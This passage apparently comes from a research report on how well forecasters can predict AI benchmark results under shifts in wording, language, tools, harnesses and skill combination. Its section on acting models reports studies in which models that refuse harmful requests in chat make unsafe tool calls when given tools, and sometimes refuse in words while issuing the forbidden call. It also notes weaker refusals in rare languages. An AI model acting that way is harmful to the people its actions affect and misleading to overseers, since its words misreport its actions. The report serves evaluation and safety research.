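The strongest exceptions follow from how language models are trained. Most learn to predict each word from the words before it. Suppose the training data include the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model learns to produce the film's title after the director's name, but gets no practice producing the name after the title. If it stores the fact in that direction only, it won't be able to answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" A forecaster who relies on surface similarity would expect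 it to succeed, because the question contains nearly the same words as the sentence.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models do fail in this way. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities, which the models could not have read elsewhere in the other order. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. The effect is similar with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

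The hypothesis also implies that the failure should disappear when the fact is in the prompt, because the model can then read the fact instead of recalling it. Berglund and colleagues report that models can reverse a fact given in the prompt. A forecaster with the right hypothesis could therefore predict that performance would change in one case and not in the other, even though the questions look much alike.

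Researchers have also tested the hypothesis by changing the training. GLM is a language model that learns to fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), it reached about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method designed to avoid the problem raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also helped a great deal. These experiments are better evidence about the cause than further rewordings would be.

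Chan cites the reversal curse as an example of how a simple, controlled setting can give clear insight into generalisation, but warns that such insights may not apply directly to any real use. Tests of the reversal curse on invented celebrities, for example, are very different from the cases a regulator worries about.

### Improbable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) starts from the same fact about training. If a model has learned mainly to produce probable text, it should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on a task where probability is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a message in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program that carried out the decoding procedure would do equally well whether the message was an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was probable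 text and 13% when it was improbable.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of both kinds of message. A forecaster who knows only GPT-4's average, 32%, has an expected Brier score of 0.218, and one who knows its rate on each kind has 0.182. This improvement of 0.036 is about nine times the most a forecaster could gain from knowing the average effect of word-level changes on Claude Opus 4.5. A nearest-neighbour baseline would achieve none of the improvement unless it compared how probable the answers are, a measure that comes from the hypothesis.

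The effect persisted in o1, a model OpenAI trained specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) tested o1 on ciphers, Pig Latin (a children's word game), reversing word lists and swapping articles with the words next to them. Like the five earlier models in the comparison, o1 was more accurate on all four tasks when the answer was probable. This doesn't establish how strong the effect is in current models. The effect can only appear where a model still makes mistakes, so an administrator would need tasks hard enough for the model under test.

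### Changes of language

Translation keeps the task the same but can change what the model has to do to solve it. A model may have read a fact a thousand times in English and never in Japanese. Whether it can use that fact in Japanese depends on how it stores the fact, so different hypotheses about storage lead to different predictions.

The administrator could adapt the design of the reversal experiments by fine-tuning a model on invented facts about people, in English only, and then asking about them in other languages. Real facts are less useful because the model may already have learned them in those languages. Script also matters, because Spanish keeps the spelling of an English name, whereas Japanese normally writes it in a different script. The table shows the predictions of four simple hypotheses.

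| How the model stores the fact | Question in Spanish | Question in Japanese, name in Japanese script | Question in Japanese, name in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a form that all its languages share | right | right | right |
| Tied to the spelling of the name | right | wrong | right |
| Tied to English | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Tied to English, but the model translates questions internally | right if it translates well | right if it translates well | right if it translates well |

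Testing only in Spanish can't distinguish the first two hypotheses, so an administrator who chose only languages in the Latin alphabet might wrongly conclude that the model shares its knowledge between languages. The first and last hypotheses make different predictions only where the model translates badly. To distinguish them, the administrator could ask the model to translate each question and check whether its wrong answers are mainly on the ones it translates badly. Real models probably mix these ways of storing facts, so a forecaster should give probabilities rather than pick one row.

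As with formatting, part of the apparent difference between languages comes from the scoring. Some multiple-choice tests score a model by the probability it assigns to each answer's wording, so an awkward translation of the right answer can lower its score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes ParaEval, which scores each answer by its best paraphrase instead. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC science questions, and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The gap also narrowed for four larger open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

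As a control, the researchers compared the original English with English translated into another language and back. ParaEval reduced the gap there too, although both versions were in English. An administrator could use the same control to estimate how much of a change in score is due to phrasing before attributing the rest to language.

Language can matter more in safety tests than these small gaps suggest, because models tend to refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that are rare in their training data.

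### Choosing changes of style

A change of style tests the model's robustness, not the forecaster's understanding, unless the forecaster has stated a hypothesis about which changes matter. An administrator who wants to use changes of style should therefore ask the forecaster to say beforehand which ones will matter, in which direction and why. As in the earlier refusal example, the test set should include both changes that the hypothesis predicts will matter and similar-looking ones that it predicts won't. For the reversal curse, the administrator could ask reversed questions about facts from fine-tuning and about facts in the prompt. For the cipher, they could use probable and improbable messages of the same length.

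## What happens to forecasts when tools are added or removed?

Adding a tool makes a large difference if the model usually fails at the step the tool takes over, and little difference otherwise. A calculator helps a model that plans well but makes arithmetic mistakes far more than it helps a model that plans badly, even if the two had the same score before. To forecast the new score, a forecaster has to know which step limits the model and how well the model will use the tool. Changing the tools is therefore a better test of the forecaster's understanding than most changes of wording, though it partly tests knowledge of software.

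A language model uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, a tool call. The program around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, carries out the call and shows the model the result. It also controls how much of the earlier conversation the model can still see. An administrator can make four kinds of change:

- Tools that supply information, such as web search. The forecaster must know how often the model fails because it lacks a fact, whether it will realise that it should search, and whether it can tell a good page from a bad one.
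- Tools that take over a computation, such as a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. The forecaster must know how often the model gets calculations wrong and whether it can set them up correctly.
- Tools that act with lasting effects, such as sending email or deleting files. Here the forecaster must also know whether the model will do things that it would refuse to help with in chat, and whether it can recover from a mistake.
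- Changes in how the harness manages memory and context. The forecaster must know what the old harness discarded, how much the task depends on it, and how well the model keeps notes.

### Finding the limiting step

Suppose an assistant has to plan a calculation, do the arithmetic and report the result. It plans correctly 90% of the time, gets the arithmetic right 50% of the time and reports correctly 95% of the time. If errors at the three steps are independent, it succeeds on about 43% of tasks (0.90 × 0.50 × 0.95).

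The administrator adds a calculator. The assistant calls it correctly 90% of the time, and the calculator then gives the right answer 99% of the time, so the arithmetic step now succeeds 89.1% of the time (0.90 × 0.99). The whole task succeeds 76% of the time (0.90 × 0.891 × 0.95). The table compares three forecasts, using the formula from the refusal example to estimate how many tasks would give 20:1 evidence against the wrong ones.

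| Forecast | Predicted success | Expected Brier score | Tasks needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old result | 43% | 0.293 | 13 |
| Assume a perfect calculator | 86% | 0.190 | 99 |
| Allow for mistakes in using it | 76% | 0.181 | (correct) |

Thirteen tasks are enough to show that copying the initial result gives a wrong forecast, but it takes about a hundred to refute a forecaster who assumes that the tool works perfectly. Asking forecasters how often the assistant will call the calculator correctly requires fewer tasks, because a single bad call refutes a forecaster who expected none.

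The old score of 43% isn't enough to identify the weak step. The assistant would also have scored 43% if it had planned correctly 50% of the time and got the arithmetic right 86% of the time. In that case it would score 42% with the calculator, because its own arithmetic was already marginally better than its use of the tool. Both hypotheses fit the initial results, but one predicts 76% with the calculator and the other predicts 42%, so adding the calculator is a good test of which one is right.

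Real forecasts involve more unknowns. If the assistant notices its bad calculator calls and does those sums itself, getting half of them right, success rises from 76% to 80%. If the instructions for using the calculator distract it, so that it plans correctly only 80% of the time, success falls to 68%. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call such losses a "tool-use tax". They measured the losses from the prompt format and the calling procedure separately from the gain from running the tool. When questions contained distracting material, the gain was often too small to offset the losses. Tools can also make a model more expensive to run. In *The Tool Illusion* (2026), giving tools to web-browsing agents generally increased the amount of text they processed, most of all for an agent with a very large tool library.

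### Memory and context

The clearest recent example of a limiting step comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's flagship model on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

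| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A forecast that copied the best Standard score would have been wrong by 37 points. Reasoning effort changed the score by about three points on the Provider Adapter, though anyone who had seen only the Standard scores would have expected a much larger effect. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%.

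A well-informed forecaster could have predicted much of this. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and compacted the conversation, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

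Adding Sol's gain of 25 points to Astra's 62.7% gives a forecast of 88%. This is too low, and the two models' gains come from different sets of games. But it is far better than copying the 62.7% unchanged, and it requires no other knowledge of Astra. An administrator who wants a demanding test should therefore avoid a harness change whose effect on a similar model is already public.

The initial results must also include the name of the harness that produced them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best was 62.7%.

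Other changes to the harness matter much less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one model's performance on two agent benchmarks stayed robust across several harnesses with different instructions, tool definitions and turn-taking rules. The model had room for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of context in these runs, so lost memory probably didn't limit its performance.

When the model and the harness are both familiar, a forecaster may not need to understand either. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used records of coding agents to estimate an ability for each model m, an ability for each harness s and a difficulty for each task j. Their forecast is

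P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ),

where σ turns any number into a probability. For pairs of model and harness that were missing from the training records, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.930 on one benchmark and 0.923 on another. Forecasting each task's average success rate scored 0.852 and 0.839, and a version fitted to all the data, including the answers, reached only 0.949 and 0.935. An administrator who pairs a known model with a known harness should use this sum as a baseline. It can't forecast a wholly new model or harness. Ge and colleagues also warn that it may stop working as developers train models together with specialised harnesses.

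### Removing a tool

The effect of removing a tool is easier to forecast than the effect of adding one, because logs record when the model called the tool. Suppose an assistant with a calculator solves 76 of 100 tasks, and used the calculator on 60 of those 76. Without it, the assistant should solve between about 16 and about 76 tasks. If it can do half of the 60 without the calculator, it will solve about 46 in total.

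No such logs exist for a tool the model has never had. The forecaster can count the old failures that a calculator would have prevented, but this doesn't show how well the model will use one. The model may also approach the task differently with a new tool. When Astra played ARC-AGI-3 with a place to run code, ARC Prize observed it writing programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Transcripts of the model choosing moves without code would have been of little use for predicting this approach.

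Even with logs, it is easy to overestimate how much a model depends on its tools. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of. The agent wrote code that only displayed the photograph again, then gave the right answer, as did a model with no tools.

The researchers tested two open-source agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that write code to examine images. They ran each with its tools and again with an instruction not to use them. The table gives scores on five of the benchmarks.

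| Benchmark | Thyme, tools | Thyme, no tools | DeepEyesV2, tools | DeepEyesV2, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (real-world images) | 82.7 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
| TreeBench (real-world images) | 38.8 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 33.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 87.7 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 83.3 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 47.3 | 41.6 | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.8 | 43.1 |

Of the problems that Thyme solved with tools, 96% were also solvable without them. For DeepEyesV2, the figure was 93%. These figures slightly overstate how little the agents needed their tools, because a problem counted as solvable if either the agent without tools or a separate model trained without them solved it. Still, a forecast that removing tools would turn every success with a logged tool call into a failure would have been badly wrong.

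When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, its answers changed from wrong to right on 9.3% of the problems and from right to wrong on 9.4%, compared with using no tools. A forecaster could try to predict which answers will change, though some of the changes may be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues also edited logs to find out what the agents relied on. One version kept the tool call but blanked out its result, and the other kept the result but deleted the call. Removing the result changed DeepEyesV2's answers less than removing the call did, which suggests that the agent often didn't need the information. An administrator could use this check to find tasks on which a tool's output affects the answers. Tools may matter much more on tasks that need current facts, or for stronger agents on harder tasks.

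Removing tools can also affect similar products differently. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) removed all of coding agents' tools except the one for running code. On a benchmark of software repairs, the cost fell by 19.9% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and rose by 14.4% for Claude, although the rise was not statistically significant.

### When the model can act

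Safety tests often record what a model writes in chat, but people increasingly give models tools that can move money or change records. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that the bare model's answers show how an agent will behave. Studies that compare the same models in chat and with tools show that this assumption often fails.

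Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests in several settings. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 83% | 79% |
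| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 85% | 78% |

Telling a model that it was an agent, without showing it any tools, made little difference to how often it refused. The presence of the tools alone accounted for between 35% and 88% of the eventual fall in refusals. Across all eight models, a forecast that copied the refusal rate in chat would have been wrong by 39 percentage points on average. Subtracting the average fall of the other seven models would have reduced that error to 22 points.

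Chat results don't reliably show which models are safer with tools, either. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. In chat, Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests and Command R 7B refused 67%. When given tools, Qwen made an unsafe call on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, while Command R did so on 10% of those it had refused. But Command R also made a call on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. A forecaster who knew this could have predicted its low rate of unsafe calls without knowing how it responds to harmful requests.

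Tools that only supply information had smaller and more consistent effects. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests with images, both with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools for every model, by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. Adding the average rise of the other ten models to each model's original rate would have given forecasts within 3 points of the actual rate on average. Because such a simple method would have come this close, a correct forecast of this shift is weak evidence that the forecaster understands how the models generalise.

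To test forecasters' understanding, an administrator could ask which requests the model will stop refusing when it is given tools. Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence that models still recognise harm when a request involves tools. They derived a measure of harmfulness from the models' activations in chat, and it also distinguished harmful from harmless requests with tools, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. But at the same measured level of harm, models refused less often with tools, and the difference was largest for the requests that measured as least harmful. This fits the hypothesis that models need a stronger signal of harm before they refuse to act, which predicts that they will mostly still refuse the worst requests but not the milder ones. A forecast that only subtracts the average fall in refusals would predict the same fall for every request.

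The evidence from model internals is incomplete. Gupta and colleagues found that a weaker refusal signal in the activations predicted unsafe tool calls in all five of their models. Restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models, but 90% in the fifth. In most of these cases the model stopped calling tools rather than making a safe call.

Takehi and colleagues propose another explanation, "context dilution", in which tool results bury the original request. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, but this is weak evidence because a model that is about to refuse would probably make few tool calls. Their experiments are more informative. Repeating the original request just before the final answer reduced failures. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image made almost no difference (34.0% and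 34.2%), so the content of the results doesn't seem to be the main cause.

A forecaster also needs to know what counts as a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes refused in words and made the forbidden tool call in the same run. Depending on the model, the wording of the operator's standing instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, so the description of the test evaluations should include those instructions in full. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that some models declined a request after already issuing the call. Training them to refuse in text made some safer with tools but left others unable to use tools properly even for harmless requests.

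These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of tools because, as Gupta and colleagues and Rodríguez and colleagues both acknowledge, the wording of the requests changed along with access to tools. Rodríguez and colleagues also used a language model to judge refusals in chat but checked the tool calls directly when the model had tools, so some of the gap could come from the scoring. Both studies used only models with publicly downloadable weights, and Rodríguez and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could.

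### Knowledge of the software

Chan notes that good predictions depend partly on understanding how an evaluation is set up. One could object that tool shifts mainly test this understanding, and not knowledge of the model. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, an engineer who had never studied Astra could have learned from the harness's code that it discarded the model's reasoning.

That is partly right, but the engineer would also have needed to know how much the model relied on its earlier reasoning. In the calculator example, the forecast depends mostly on two facts about the model, its 50% success at arithmetic and its 90% success at calling the tool, and less on the 99% accuracy of the calculator software.

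An administrator can reduce the problem by giving every forecaster the same documentation, including each tool's error rate and what the harness keeps in memory. The control group could then be software engineers who have this documentation but haven't studied the model. If the developer forecasts better than they do, knowledge of the software is unlikely to be the reason.

It also helps to test several models with the same tools, because the software alone doesn't explain why Qwen made so many more unsafe calls than Command R. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) points out that researchers rarely measure how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness, and it varies the two independently on a fixed set of tasks. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) also separates the parts of the harness by testing all 32 combinations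 of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-review. Each extra component doubles the number of combinations, so most administrators could test only a few components this way.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. A regulator deciding whether to approve a whole product needs its developer to understand the harness as well as the model, since users will get both. If the test is meant to support a claim about the model itself, the administrator should also score predictions of when the model will call a tool, whether the call will be correct and whether the model would have succeeded without the tool.

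## Do new combinations of familiar skills test a hypothesis about mechanism?

New combinations of familiar skills can be a good test of mechanism. The initial evaluations cover every component skill, and only the combination is new. A forecaster who relies on similarity will therefore expect success, while one with a hypothesis about how the model joins its skills may predict failure. In several recent experiments, models that were good at each skill failed at the combination. The main weakness of this test is that nobody outside the developer can be sure the combination was new to the model. The model may also divide the task into different skills than the administrator does.

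### What the component scores predict

Suppose the coding assistant from the earlier example repairs 90% of faulty programs and translates 80% of programs into JavaScript. The administrator asks it to repair and translate a program in one go. Averaging the two nearest cases gives a forecast of 85%, which is too high because the assistant can't do both more often than it translates correctly. If its failures at the two skills are independent, it should succeed 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8).

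Without independence, the component scores still limit the result. If the assistant never fails at both skills on the same program, it fails on 30% of programs and succeeds on 70%. If it also fails to translate every program that it fails to repair, it succeeds on 80%. In general, for success rates a and b,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b).

An observed success rate of 45% is far below this range, so combining the skills must itself add difficulty. About 19 tasks would give 20:1 evidence for a success rate of 45% over one of 72%, by the formula from the refusal example.

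The range is useful only for a few reliable skills. For two skills at 50% it runs from 0% to 50%, and for ten skills at 90% it runs from 0% to 90%, although independence predicts 35%. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The combined task requires both skills and nothing else.
- The inputs are as hard as those in the initial evaluations. This can fail because the assistant translates its own repaired program, which may be longer or messier than the programs in the translation test.
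- The prompt, the room for an answer and the grading don't make either skill harder than it was alone.
- The administrator has measured all three success rates on enough tasks. With only 20 combined tasks, an assistant whose true rate is 70% would score 45% or less about 2% of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, show how easily test conditions can change a score. On 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, eight reasoning models solved both problems in a single attempt 8.2% of the time on average. But both answers had to fit within 10,240 tokens, which was the limit for each problem when the models solved them in stages, so some attempts may have failed for lack of room. In the staged version, four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt omitted the first problem and 57.2% of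 the time when it included the first problem's answer. That answer was no help with the mathematics, and the instructions also differed between the two prompts, so something in the prompt other than the problem itself changed the success rate by 21 percentage points.

A combined task can get harder even when one of the skills it requires gets easier. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tests audio models on tasks in which a background noise indicates which part of a recording matters. When the speech was louder relative to the noise, two models transcribed it better as a separate task but did worse on the combined task, because the cue was harder to hear.

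Checking each item separately avoids some of these problems. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of items on which a model gets each step right alone but the combination wrong. If the steps are f and then g, the model must produce f(x) from x and g(f(x)) from f(x), so g is tested on the same input it would have in the combined task. In the coding example, the assistant would get both steps right on at least 70% of programs and the combination right on 45%, so the gap would be at least 25 points. Press and colleagues documented such gaps in GPT-3 models in 2022, using two-step questions about celebrities and other facts, and the 2025 paper found them in newer models too.

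### Finding out why the combination fails

A score of 45% refutes the forecast of 72% but doesn't explain the shortfall. The assistant might overlook one of the two instructions, have trouble translating its own repaired programs, or reach a length limit. Two further tests would distinguish between these explanations. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation alone accounted for the whole shortfall.

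| Explanation | One request, more room to answer | Two requests, one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks an instruction | 45% | 72% |
| Struggles with its own repaired programs | 45% | 45% |
| Runs out of room | 72% | 72% |

A forecaster who predicts both results correctly has shown much more than one who only expected the combination to be hard.

Small models do overlook instructions. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) asked Qwen models to make two edits to a record in one request. In the language tasks, on the pairs of edits that qualified for the analysis, the 7-billion-parameter model made the earlier edit in 71.5% of its outputs and the later one in only 10.1%. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, made the earlier edit in 60.3% and the later one in 30.2%. Language was an exception to the study's main pattern, in which the models more often omitted the earlier edit.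 That pattern does not fit the explanation that the models have room for only one edit and make whichever comes first. A forecaster who knew only the main pattern would have correctly predicted that the models would fail on the language tasks, but would have been wrong about which edit they omitted more often.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that when a prompt teaches skills through examples, success depends on recognising that the task combines them and matching each skill to the right step. In the sound experiments, different models had trouble at different stages. An administrator therefore needs a score for each stage as well as for the final answer.

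### Keeping the parts and changing the combinations

In most tests of new combinations, the parts change somewhat too. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, devised a way to limit this. They call the basic parts atoms and the ways of joining them compounds. Their method splits a data set so that both halves contain similar proportions of each atom but very different proportions of each compound. They measure the overlap between two distributions P and Q with the Chernoff coefficient,

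C_α(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. Divergence is one minus this coefficient, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds.

In a simplified version of their film example, half the initial questions have the form "Who directed this film?" and half have the form "Did this person produce this film?". Half the test questions ask who produced a film, and half ask whether a person directed it. "Who", "did", "direct" and "produce" are equally common in both sets, so atom divergence is 0. No combination of question word and verb appears in both sets, so compound divergence is 1.

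If one in ten of the initial questions uses a test combination, split evenly between the two, the coefficient becomes 0.1^0.1 = 0.79, so compound divergence falls from 1 to 0.21. With α = 0.5 it would fall only to 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose α = 0.1 because whether a compound appears in training at all matters more than how often it appears.

In real data sets, the atoms are the rules that generated each example and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. An algorithm builds the two sets one example at a time, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 and making compound divergence as large as it can, about 0.7 in practice.

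Keysers and colleagues applied this to two benchmarks. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network must turn commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into a sequence of actions. In CFQ, which Keysers and colleagues created, it must turn questions, many about films, into database queries. CFQ has 239,357 questions. The table shows the accuracy of three kinds of network, each trained from scratch.

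| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Although the training and test examples looked fairly similar, a forecaster who copied results from the random split would have been wrong by about 80 to 99 points. But a forecaster could have done better without a hypothesis about the networks. Across many splits of CFQ, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11% to 22% for differences in length, so anyone who had seen a few splits could have fitted a line and extended it. Predicting the kind of error would have been a better test of understanding. On one CFQ split, the most common error was to leave out a clause,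 such as the one for "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

*-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell with compound divergence for networks designed to combine parts. All these networks learned the task from the benchmark's own training set, so the split controlled what they were trained on. These benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest because a modern language model has been trained on a vast amount of other text, and its developer can't make a combination new to it just by splitting a benchmark. An administrator can still use the method to choose initial and test evaluations, but this only ensures that the combinations are new to the forecaster.

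### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

A test of combinations may measure something else if the combined problems are also longer or need a new idea. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) separate these cases in mathematics. Their 40 problem generators produce matched training and test sets of three types, which they call exploratory, compositional and transformative. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems for each setting.

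| Type | Example of training problems | Example of a test problem | Change in test accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a harder version | Count rectangles in an octagon | Count rectangles in a 12-sided figure | +53 points on logic puzzles, +8 on geometry |
| Compositional: two skills together | Find the highest common factor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of two polynomials | None on this pair, about +6 on many others, +15 at best |
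| Transformative: a new strategy | Count words of a fixed length case by case | Count words of any length by subtracting the invalid ones | Little or none in most settings, −30 on matrix rank |

In the compositional setting, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills after training. In one pair of skills, its accuracy at rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. A forecaster who expected these gains to carry over to combinations of the skills would have been wrong almost every time.

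The transformative problems are poorly suited to a prediction test because most results are close to zero. Results on the exploratory problems can be extrapolated from easier versions. That leaves the compositional problems, but the product rule doesn't apply to them because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that can't be solved by using one skill and then the other. Finding the highest common factor of two polynomials, for example, requires recognising that a method for whole numbers has a counterpart for polynomials, and a model may fail to do this even if it can use both skills reliably. A low score on these problems is therefore weaker evidence that a model has trouble combining skills than a low score on repairing and then translating a program.

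### Does reinforcement learning teach models to combine skills?

The cleanest experiments use invented skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function changes a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so no text from the model's original training could have contained these names in combination. The model saw the definitions only in the first stage of training and afterwards had to apply the functions from memory.

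The researchers then trained copies of the model in different ways and tested them on nested functions, such as func_2 applied to the output of func_16. The test functions did not appear in this second stage of training. After reinforcement learning on single functions, accuracy on them reached about 90%. The independence forecasts in the last row are calculated from this figure.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
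|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Forecast from independence | 81% | 73% |

Two skills at 90% each should give a success rate of at least 80% when combined, so a result below 25% is a large failure to combine them. The model often seems to have failed because it ignored the combination. On problems with three functions, more than half of the responses from the copy trained on single functions did this, for example by working out only one function. After training on pairs, this mistake disappeared and most of the remaining errors were in applying individual functions. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the mistakes, so the exact shares depend on its judgement.

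This supports the hypothesis that combining functions is a separate skill that practice on single functions doesn't teach. The hypothesis predicts that the skill will carry over to other tasks, and it did carry over to Countdown, in which a player has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. A model that had learned basic Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Further training on single string functions raised this to about 20%, but training that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. A model that had practised combining string functions but hadn't learned basic Countdown failed completely. Judging by surface similarity, one would hardly expect practice with nested string functions to help with arithmetic.

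Some results in the study would not be good tests of a forecaster. After training on pairs, the model scored 64% on two functions and 27% on three, which is about 0.42 times the two-function score. Multiplying by 0.42 again gives 11% for four functions, close to the 15% that Yuan and colleagues observed.

Their results agree with OMEGA's on the main point, since the OMEGA models practised only separate skills and gained little on combinations. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry on tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Training on single operations did little for sequences, while training on sequences also improved or preserved performance on single operations. The gap was largest when a model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. On these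 branching tasks, all the models handled single operations nearly perfectly, but the model trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems grew larger. A small trial on requests that need several tool calls showed the same pattern.

He and colleagues explain this with a bound that extends the earlier arithmetic:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, and C measures how much more common any situation is across the whole combined task than in the single-step data. In the coding example, an equal mix of repairs and translations has an average error rate of 15%. If the combined task contains the same kinds of program, C is 2, so failure can't exceed 30%, which gives the same 70% lower limit on success as before. If long programs make up 10% of the single-step tests but half of the combined tasks, C rises to 10 and the bound no longer rules out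 complete failure. If the combined task creates situations that never occur in the single-step data, as merging branches can, even perfect component scores don't guarantee any success on the combined task.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems, each using the previous answer. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. Scores stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone, but reached about 40% after a warm-up on combinations and about 50% after subsequent reinforcement learning.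 With only functions that preserve string length, the warm-up reached 48% and later training 61%. Reinforcement learning alone still stayed below 3%, so strings growing too long don't explain the failure.

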